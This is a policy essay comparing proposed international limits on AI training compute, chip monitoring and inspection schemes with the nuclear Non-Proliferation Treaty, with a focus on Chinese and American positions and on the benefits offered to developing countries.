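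Under the draft, nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model). A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The developer could go ahead if the agency did not reply or ask for more time within 30 days. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need to be reported.

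The draft also limits hardware. Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility monitored by the agency. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and expect them to change. The head of the agency could change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could also exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

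One legal division remains, between members and non-members. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and as a last resort they could use force against a project heading towards superintelligence. A state could join on the same terms as the United States, which the NPT does not allow India to do.

### What a threshold means in practice

Two thresholds are already law, and both are much milder. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

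California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law requires permission to train a model or distinguishes between Chinese and American developers.

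A rough formula shows how large these numbers are. Training compute is about six times the number of the model's parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. An H100 can in theory perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a more realistic rate. At that rate, 10,000 chips would complete the training run in about 104 days. A company with 1,000 chips would need almost three years.

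| Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: report first | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: duties | 29 days | 289 days |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | (The example model is finished) | 104 days | 2.9 years |
| 10^26 | SB 53: duties | 289 days | 7.9 years |

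The example model would fall under the European law but not the Californian one, and it uses 36 times the compute the draft treaty would permit. With the same ratio of data to parameters, the largest permitted model would have about 67 billion parameters.

The same arithmetic explains the limit of 16 chips. Sixteen chips running continuously would take about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, so the international agency could reasonably leave them alone. But they would pass the reporting line in 18 days. A university department with a modest cluster would have to report such a run to the agency, and so would small users in every country, as well as the leading companies.

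### A ceiling and a permit

Suppose governments draw a line at 10^25 FLOP, and two companies both want to train the 400-billion-parameter model. One has 10,000 chips and the other has 1,000.

If the line is a ceiling, the larger company reaches it after 29 days and has to stop with 72 per cent of its planned training undone. The smaller company can then catch up, reaching the ceiling 260 days later. From then on the two may have models of the same size, however many chips the larger company buys.

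If companies need a permit to train a model past 10^25 FLOP and only the larger company has one, the larger company finishes its model after 104 days. The smaller company must stop at 10^25 FLOP until it gets a permit. The larger company can go even further in its next run, so the gap grows with every model it trains. The larger company would therefore have good reason to support such a rule.

An agency could give a permit to any company that passed a published test, with no limit on the number of permits. A smaller company would then face an extra cost but could still get a permit. Latecomers would be excluded if governments stopped issuing permits or set a condition that latecomers could not meet, as the NPT did with its 1967 cut-off. One such condition would be a record of having trained frontier models safely.

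The distinction also explains why a compute threshold alone reveals little about hierarchy. The Diffusion Rule and California's SB 53 both used 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 requires a company that trains a model above that threshold to publish documents, whereas under the Diffusion Rule a company in Nairobi could expect the US government to refuse it a copy of the model's weights.

A ceiling is less equal than it looks, however, because the leaders could keep the models they have already built. The draft treaty doesn't require anyone to delete models trained above its limit, and members would get no access to one another's models without the owner's consent. An American company that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty could go on using it, while a newcomer could legally train a model with at most a hundredth of that compute. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly let the recognised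 nuclear-weapon states keep their bombs.

Leading companies would also keep their better training methods, which get more ability out of the same compute. The draft restricts research that makes AI more capable or efficient, so it would stop rivals from developing better methods. Chinese open-weight models would reduce this advantage, since anyone who had downloaded one before the treaty would still have it.

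A rule could partly solve the problem by limiting the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, or by requiring their owners to share access. Limits on use would be much harder to get the leading countries to accept. The draft does not include them, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller proposal from the same institute, would also preserve access to current, safe AI applications.

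### Where China would stand

China was a restricted state under the Diffusion Rule, with no way to change that status under the rule, but it would be one of the principal powers under the draft treaty. The fuller proposal envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft reserves five of the fifteen seats on its agency's council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

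China's place under a closed permit system is harder to predict, because China is much closer to the frontier in models than in chips. Huxiu's Chinese translation of a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether an AI agent can solve software problems from a command line, the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 56.2 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 65 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. American companies have since released stronger models, so these scores show the gap as it was in early 2026.

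The gap in chips is far larger. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, while *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that unnamed owners in China hold between 5 and 6 per cent of all frontier chips. The true Chinese share is probably higher, since that figure leaves out chips with named Chinese owners and any that the researchers could not trace.

China's position would therefore depend on what a cut-off measured. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. If governments had given permits only to developers who had already passed 10^25 FLOP, V3 would not have qualified DeepSeek for one.

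A cut-off based on ability might well have included DeepSeek. Its R1 model, which it built on V3, scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6 per cent, according to the same translation. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to prefer a cut-off of this kind. An American who wanted to keep the group small would prefer to count FLOP, and could defend that choice on technical grounds because regulators can measure compute before training begins.

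American export policy also changes the gap that such a cut-off would record. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales to China of some fairly advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The conditions included a ban on military use, outside testing and a 50 per cent cap on sales. The Fudan writers see this as a strategy, arguing that a complete embargo would speed up China's own chip industry, whereas a limited supply of slower chips could keep a rival behind for a long time.

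Some American analysts fear the opposite. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security warned that selling China every chip the new policy made eligible could narrow the gap between the two countries. Both sides agree that Washington has some control over how far behind China is. This makes Beijing suspicious of any cut-off based on training compute, because the United States could help decide, before negotiations began, whether China qualified.

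Chinese officials still describe their country as shut out. In September 2026, after the United States accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, China's Commerce Ministry said Washington was pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

A universal ceiling would suit China better than either a country list or a closed permit system. It would stop the American laboratories first. Under the draft treaty, members could also normally expect approval to buy chips from one another, which would reverse the current rule. But the draft restricts research into more advanced chip manufacturing, so Chinese manufacturers might have to stop trying to catch up with Taiwan's factories. Approval to buy chipmaking machinery would also depend on how likely the buyer seemed to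 divert it or leave the treaty, and China's rivals would probably not consider China a low risk.

Guo counted China among the developing countries that the United States was holding back. But if governments chose a closed system and China qualified for a permit, China would be helping to exclude Brazil and Indonesia from the technology. It could then expect them to make the same complaint that Sha Zukang remembered developing countries making about the nuclear powers in 1995.

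## What states that accept limits would receive

The developing countries that resented the nuclear powers in 1995 had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons partly in exchange for promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. The nuclear powers have kept both promises only in part.

### How the two nuclear promises turned out

States did receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA assists about 150 countries with nuclear methods in medicine, farming and energy, although only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations. States never received the low-cost peaceful nuclear explosions that Article V offered. The countries that export nuclear equipment also undercut the bargain in 2008 by exempting India from their usual conditions, which gave India civilian nuclear trade while it kept its bombs and stayed outside the treaty.

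The record on disarmament is harder to judge. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Nearly all of that reduction came from decisions by Washington and Moscow and agreements between them, and New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons. China's arsenal has grown to about 600 warheads by outside estimates, roughly double its size in 2020.

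In its papers for the treaty's 2026 review cycle, China discusses both promises, mostly as things other countries should do. It defends every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy and asks all nuclear-weapon states to declare that they do not seek to keep their weapons forever. China would have to make that declaration too, but the declaration would commit it to little because it sets no date. According to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

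The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain was weak partly because a state without the bomb took on its duties when it joined, while the benefits depended on what richer and better-armed states chose to do later. A government asked to accept limits on AI could reasonably want to know what it would get and when.

### What Chinese texts ask for

Chinese proposals on AI focus much more on benefits than on limits. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which called for helping developing countries build up their AI abilities and their voice in global governance. In the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) count 143 states that co-sponsored or supported the resolution. China followed it that September with the *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For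 Good and For All* (2024).

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is broader. Its principles include respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, safety and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation, according to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a further plan in July 2026. It covers eight areas and, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), calls for more inclusive computing services and wider sharing of open-source AI.

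Jiang Tianjiao, who wants red lines for military AI, explains the reasoning behind these requests in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025). Jiang shares the complaint about monopoly and adds that reliance on foreign technology traps developing countries in "starting behind and staying behind". Jiang presents Chinese open models as a way out because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them.

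The strongest demand came on 26 October 2026, when Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that every country has the right to possess "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*). In its 2023 initiative, China had referred to an equal right to develop and use AI. Other states can respect a right to develop AI just by not interfering, but a country with no chips and few engineers cannot possess the foundational capabilities unless someone supplies them. Guo did not say whether these capabilities include advanced chips.

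Article IV of the NPT also recognises a right, but ties it to the promise not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. Guo attached no such condition, and neither did Xi Jinping when he announced China's main offers in July 2026, in *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026). Countries can take up these offers without stopping or limiting anything, so the offers are foreign aid and are little evidence of what Beijing or anyone else would accept in return for a ceiling on training.

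### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main vehicle for this aid is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua reported that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Guo said then that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South.

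According to the RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI. The RCC also lists wider access to AI and safe, trustworthy systems among WAICO's aims. Neither list includes inspections, licences or compute thresholds. WAICO therefore looks more like the development side of the IAEA without the safeguards.

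China also benefits. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, observes that becoming the world's "norms-setter" for AI is a major achievement. If dozens of countries train their officials in China and adopt compatible standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. That is no reason for a poor country to refuse, but it might ask who will run WAICO. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

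### What China has delivered

Xi made three quantified offers in his speech, which Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) also reports. The table lists them alongside China's record so far and the two requests that matter most to countries without an AI industry.

| | Offer | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 places over five years | Workshops for 38 people from 21 countries (October 2025) and for representatives of 37 countries (September 2026) |
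| MAZU, an AI weather-warning system | Use in 30 countries | Deployed in seven countries by April 2026; used through the cloud in more than 40 |
| Centres for applying AI | One each for six regional groupings | A centre for the BRICS countries, opened before the speech; a published plan for one with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation |
| Open models | Wider sharing | More than 400 models in Alibaba's Qwen series, with over a billion downloads by February 2026 |
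| Computing power | More inclusive services | Mostly commercial data centres |

Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or seven or eight a year for each of about 130 countries. That is few per country but a large increase on earlier training. To provide 1,000 places a year, China would have to hold 26 workshops the size of the one in October 2025. Companies can work on a larger scale. Huawei alone has agreed to train 20,000 young people in Peru, four times the number in Xi's offer.

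Xi's target of 30 countries for MAZU is ambiguous. More than 40 already used the system through the cloud in April, so reaching 30 would be progress only if he meant full deployment. China has continued to deliver the system, giving Djibouti version 2.0 during the July conference, according to Xinhua.

Open models are the most convincing benefit. Yao Xu and colleagues report that developers had built more than 200,000 models on Qwen. A team in Uganda used it to make Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages, and Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen in a model for South-East Asian languages. Downloads are a poor measure of benefit, since one developer may download a model many times and most users may live in rich countries. The Ugandan model is better evidence, because a large American company would have little commercial reason to make it.

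Computing power is the scarcest item, and China has supplied it to other countries mainly through business deals. Tencent is investing more than $150 million in cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai. Malaysia has built a national system on Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. These projects give customers an alternative to American suppliers, but Alibaba's prices may also be too high for countries that cannot afford Amazon's.

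The Fudan team argues that cooperation should go beyond short-term training, equipment sales and access to platforms, to avoid creating new forms of dependence. It also acknowledges that some projects are still unproven. Guo announced in October that China had published a two-year progress report on its capacity-building plan, and said that it treated access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. Most items in the table are still about access to technology.

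### Limits without benefits, and benefits without limits

The NPT put restraint and reward into one document. Most plans for AI contain one or the other.

| Arrangement | What a state accepts | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, for a state without the bomb | No nuclear weapons, and IAEA safeguards | Help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise of disarmament talks |
| OpenAI founders' proposal, 2023 | Inspection of projects above a threshold | Nothing specific; projects below the threshold stay free |
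| Aguirre's statement, 2026 | National licensing and a halt to the most dangerous work | Nothing specific; Aguirre welcomes capacity building but does not demand it |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence, 2025 | A ceiling on training and monitoring of chips | Normally, approval to buy chips from other members |
| AI Diffusion Rule, for a middle-group country | An agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security | A doubled quota of chips |
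| WAICO | No limit on AI among its main functions | Wider access to AI, shared standards and support for open-source AI |

Among the plans for an international agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty comes closest to a full exchange of benefits for limits. But the approval to buy chips that members receive would matter mainly because members would refuse to sell chips to non-members. A country that can already buy chips freely would gain no new access by joining, though it would share in any safety the treaty brought.

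The United Nations has focused on how AI's benefits are shared. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of its advisory body on AI, warned that widening digital divides could limit those benefits to a handful of states, companies and individuals, and recommended a Global Fund on AI. According to the UN's *Objective 5.9*, governments then asked the secretary-general for ways to pay for capacity building through voluntary contributions only. The secretary-general's 2025 report includes loans and guarantees as well as grants in "financing", so recipients might have to repay some of the help.

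The Diffusion Rule was the only AI arrangement in the table that specified what states would receive for cooperating. It offered extra chips, a larger benefit than anything in China's training programme, but was still immediately criticised as hierarchical. A country that accepted the offer stayed in the middle group.

### Whether benefits would answer the comparison

The NPT already has a provision on shared benefits, Article IV, so adding one to an AI agreement would not by itself make the agreement less like the NPT. Chinese commentators still called the treaty a fraud in 1968, and by 1995 Article IV's poor record had become another grievance.

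The comparison contains two complaints. One is that a country accepting limits will go without useful technology, which enough training, chips and models could fix. The other is that it will permanently have a lower status than other states, which benefits such as weather forecasts would not change. India, the clearest case, has had civilian nuclear trade since 2008 and still won't join the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

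For many countries the first complaint may be the important one. A government with no prospect of training a frontier model loses little from a limit it would never reach, and might gladly accept one in exchange for cheap access and engineers of its own. Sha Zukang's account of 1995 gives this some support, since many sponsors of indefinite extension were small, poor countries. They may have cared more about stopping their neighbours from getting the bomb than about equality with the United States. But a rule that treats such countries well could still offend India, Brazil or Indonesia, which may expect to build advanced systems one day.

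China is a donor in capacity building, so a fund for the global South would pay for part of what Chinese diplomats request on other countries' behalf but leave American chip controls on China in place. In return for Chinese limits, the United States would have to offer advanced chips, chipmaking machinery or an equal limit on its own laboratories. Amodei and others most want to withhold the chips and machinery.

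The value of a benefit also depends on whether the giver can take it back. Engineers keep their training, and a university that has downloaded a model's weights keeps the model. But a company can cut off access to a model on its servers overnight, and a government that reviews another country's chip quota every year can end it just as quickly. Countries that depend on benefits that can be withdrawn remain in a lower class, however generous the terms. They would be more secure if the limits they accepted lapsed whenever the benefits stopped, a protection the NPT never gave its members.

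### The danger in sharing

Security officials worry most about the benefits that leave a country most independent, such as open models, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall it once it is released. The RAND findings that Xiao Qian cites show why this worry is reasonable. Nuclear suppliers had an easier task because they could export a reactor and send inspectors to check that the fuel stayed inside.

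The Chinese writer Lang (2025) argues in *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial*, an essay in a Brazilian journal, that AI is so easy to use and spreads so fast that it may threaten national security even more than nuclear weapons do. An American official could use that claim to defend export controls, but Lang concludes from it that governments trying to gain an advantage over one another become less willing to cooperate on rules. The essay also praises China for sharing open-source technology but does not discuss whether this makes AI spread faster.

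Chinese officials reply that countries should manage the danger together and not use it as a reason to exclude anyone. In the July speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above another's. Science and Technology Daily reported that Zhou Haibing of the economic planning agency took the same position in June, rejecting closed and monopolistic development and promising to explore cooperation between regulators.

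Yao Xu and colleagues make the idea more specific. They want China to help countries in the global South identify and prevent AI risks, and to share information about threats. They also describe a planned safety network between China and South-East Asian countries, which would assess algorithms, give early warning of risky models, detect deepfakes and coordinate emergencies. This would be useful, particularly in countries without an effective AI regulator. But it deals mostly with models already in circulation. If a model can help someone make a virus, a warning may come too late, and the countries with the weakest public health systems would probably suffer most.

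A second Chinese reply is that monopoly is dangerous too. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told the September workshop that conflict and instability will follow if a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources and the gap between rich and poor widens further (Global Times, *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*, 2026). Liu's argument is plausible over decades, but it supports sharing AI in general, not publishing any particular model. A government could share nearly everything and still hold back the few systems that fail a test for biological risk, which is roughly what Xiao proposes.

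The security objection also applies to only some of what China offers. Weather warnings and courses for officials carry almost no risk. Chips carry more, but unlike weights they stay in a building that inspectors can visit, and the data centre's operator can check who is training what. Shared computing power might therefore suit both sides better than open weights, provided the operator could not cut users off. Several countries could own a data centre jointly to prevent that. The six regional centres Xi announced might become shared data centres of this kind if they had enough chips, but for now China describes them as centres for applying AI.

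## Who inspects, who decides and in which forum

A country that uses a shared data centre has to trust the people who run it. A company that opens its own data centre to inspectors has to trust whoever sent them, a problem the recognised nuclear powers largely avoided because the NPT doesn't require them to accept inspections.

### Two kinds of nuclear inspection

Safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear material in a state without nuclear weapons. Inspectors check the accounts, take measurements, seal containers and install cameras, mainly to detect the loss of a "significant quantity". This is set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

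The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have signed "voluntary offer" agreements instead. Each government gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, the agency chooses which to inspect, and the government can take a facility off the list. China's agreement came into force in 1989, three years before China joined the treaty. The agency inspects only a few of the listed facilities, because its budget is limited and there is little point in verifying that a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons has not diverted material to make more.

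These offers began as a response to West German and Japanese fears in the 1960s that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and expose their trade secrets, while American competitors faced neither problem. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would accept safeguards on its own nuclear activities, except those of direct significance to national security. His promise eased the commercial concern but did not change the military inequality.

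The five also have more influence over what happens after an inspection. Inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, none with a veto. The board can report a state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with China in favour. On the Security Council, each of the five can veto any penalty against itself or a friendly state. Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons, therefore faces stricter inspection than China and cannot veto penalties against itself.

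### The same inspection for both countries

An AI agency could treat the United States and China equally by inspecting everything in both, or by letting each choose what to show. The second option would be nearly useless because, at the rates used earlier, an exempt military site with 10,000 H100 chips could reach the draft superintelligence treaty's ceiling on training in about three days. An effective rule would have to cover data centres that serve armies and intelligence agencies, the kind of site that Johnson's exception kept closed to inspectors.

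Rivals have accepted such visits before, under the New START treaty rather than the NPT. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year of the other's nuclear forces, and inspectors visited missile and bomber bases until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. China has never accepted comparable inspections of its nuclear forces.

For the laboratories, an equal rule might work out as follows.

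| What inspectors would need | American laboratories | Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A count of all large groups of chips | Declare data centres at home and abroad, including any that serve the government | Declare chips owned at home and rented abroad, including any bought in breach of American export rules |
| Records of large training runs | Show some of their training methods to foreigners | The same, since publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal how the developer trained it |
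| Tests before release | Give access to models that they keep secret | Give access to models that they may soon publish anyway |
| Visits at short notice | Admit people whom Beijing trusts | Admit people whom Washington trusts |

The first row would be the hardest for China to accept. A full declaration of chips would reveal to Washington which smuggling routes had worked and where Chinese companies were renting computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in overseas data centres. Beijing might reasonably refuse to make such a declaration while those controls remained, even if every American company had to make one too.

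American companies would have different worries. They own most of the world's AI compute, so they would receive most of the inspections. Their closed models are also worth far more to a spy than models anyone can download.

Staffing the agency would also be difficult. Under IAEA safeguards agreements, a state can refuse a particular inspector. If the United States refused Chinese inspectors and China refused American ones, the agency would need people from other countries who could judge a frontier training run, many of whom work for the companies they would be inspecting.

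### Chips that show where they are

An agency could make fewer visits if it could check chips from a distance. The simplest method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at a distance of at most

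*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* kilometres.

If a server in Singapore gets a correct answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's key or breaking the security around it. The check needs no information about what the chip is computing.

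In May 2025 American senators introduced a bill that would have required location checks on exported AI chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain, and submit documents about, alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that the company had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would give hackers a way to attack everyone who used the chips.

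The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, and it may have had another motive. Washington had agreed only about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. That motive has probably persisted. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the more powerful H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne.

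Still, the objection doesn't depend on finding a back door in the H20. A chip could support location checks without allowing remote shutdown, but a buyer can't easily confirm that a given chip does. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that its maker can update, and an American maker has to obey American law. A Chinese company that accepted a location check would have to trust what Nvidia said about the chip, and trust Congress not to require more later.

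The United States would have the same problem with equipment made in China. American governments have kept Huawei out of telephone networks for years over much the same fear, and no American laboratory would willingly let a Huawei device monitor its data centre. The inspecting side, meanwhile, worries that the owner might tamper with a device to hide a training run.

Engineers who work on verifying nuclear disarmament have tried to solve this problem with joint designs and random selection. Suppose the two countries build 100 identical monitoring devices to a published design, and each may take 20 of them apart, chosen at random. If someone has altered 10 of the 100, the chance that a search of 20 misses all of them is

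(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095.

The search would therefore find at least one altered device about 90 per cent of the time, provided the examiners could recognise the alteration. It would work equally well for both countries. It would not detect a weakness in the shared design that only one side knew about, and it would not cover software installed afterwards. This is easier to arrange for a simple box that monitors a data centre's network cables than for the AI chips themselves, whose designs are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets.

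### Why Beijing prefers the United Nations

Even if both countries trusted a device, an institution would still have to receive its readings and decide what to do about them. China says the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI.

The fullest account of the phrase "main channel" is in Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*. Both work at Fudan University, and Jiang Tianjiao is the scholar who called for red lines on military AI. They explain that a main channel connects existing institutions, aligns their rules and makes sure that shared needs are met, with the willing cooperation of governments and companies. It does not have exclusive control. Such an institution would be much weaker than an IAEA for AI and would not need inspectors.

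The UN already does a lot of this work. Jiang and Jiang cite a UN count of 729 AI projects run by 53 of its bodies. The number of projects had risen 79 per cent in a year. Nearly a hundred countries have completed, begun or signed up for an assessment by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, of how ready they are for AI. Colombia's constitutional court cited UNESCO's ethics recommendation when it ruled on how judges may use generative AI. The UN can clearly influence governments that want advice, but it is less clear whether it could restrain a government that doesn't want it.

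Jiang and Jiang acknowledge that responsibility for AI at the UN is scattered among overlapping offices, that most of the rules are voluntary, and that the need for consensus pushes sensitive subjects off the agenda. General Assembly resolutions on AI have mostly avoided military uses, and the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. An inspectorate with the same limits could not enter the data centres that matter most for applying a rule equally.

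The two scholars are more critical of the alternatives to the UN. They repeat the official complaint about exclusive "small circles" and say the European Union wants to seize the power to make rules. They also say the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is using its early start to gain a dominant role. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies strengthened the OECD's position by placing the secretariat of their AI partnership there. But the scholars concede that small groups often began earlier, coordinate better and have more interests in common, and they worry that some governments will lose interest in the UN as a result.

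Li Yan (2026), in *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is less suspicious of forums outside the UN. Li, who directs research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, also calls the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative platform. But Li credits the G7 with issuing codes of conduct early, and describes the AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India as new platforms alongside China's annual conference. Li is concerned that AI develops quickly while global institutions move gradually and by consensus, and so recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms".

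Li's description of the summits is more accurate. China signed the declaration at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. It also signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The hosts chose whom to invite and set the agenda, but they did not exclude China.

Choosing the UN also benefits Beijing. China has a veto in the Security Council, and in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, it can count on wide support from developing countries, as it did for its 2024 resolution on capacity building. An American official could object that China has picked the forum where it is strongest, but a Kenyan official might not mind, because Kenya has no vote in the G7.

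In August 2025 the General Assembly created both of the new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and are to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

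Neither body can inspect a laboratory, grant a licence or order anyone to stop. There is no agreement on what an inspector should look for. The panel could help with this earlier problem if its experts can agree on which AI abilities are dangerous.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States firmly opposed any attempt by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI, according to Jiang and Jiang. Trump took the same position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, though he was willing to talk to Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

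### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

Chinese and American officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries at the time of writing, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

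According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side appears to have treated the Geneva talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, somewhat like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

Trump and Xi agreed to try talks again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who proposed releasing models in stages, wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) just before the new talks began. Given the pace of development and the growing number of incidents, Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

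The first China-US dialogue on AI took place in New York in September, during trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue together with progress on tariffs and investment, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Discussing AI during trade talks gives it the attention of very senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue.

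The two governments published their accounts of Xi's state visit to Washington within a day of each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". Both announced a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither sentence about the channel defines an incident or names the officials who would answer.

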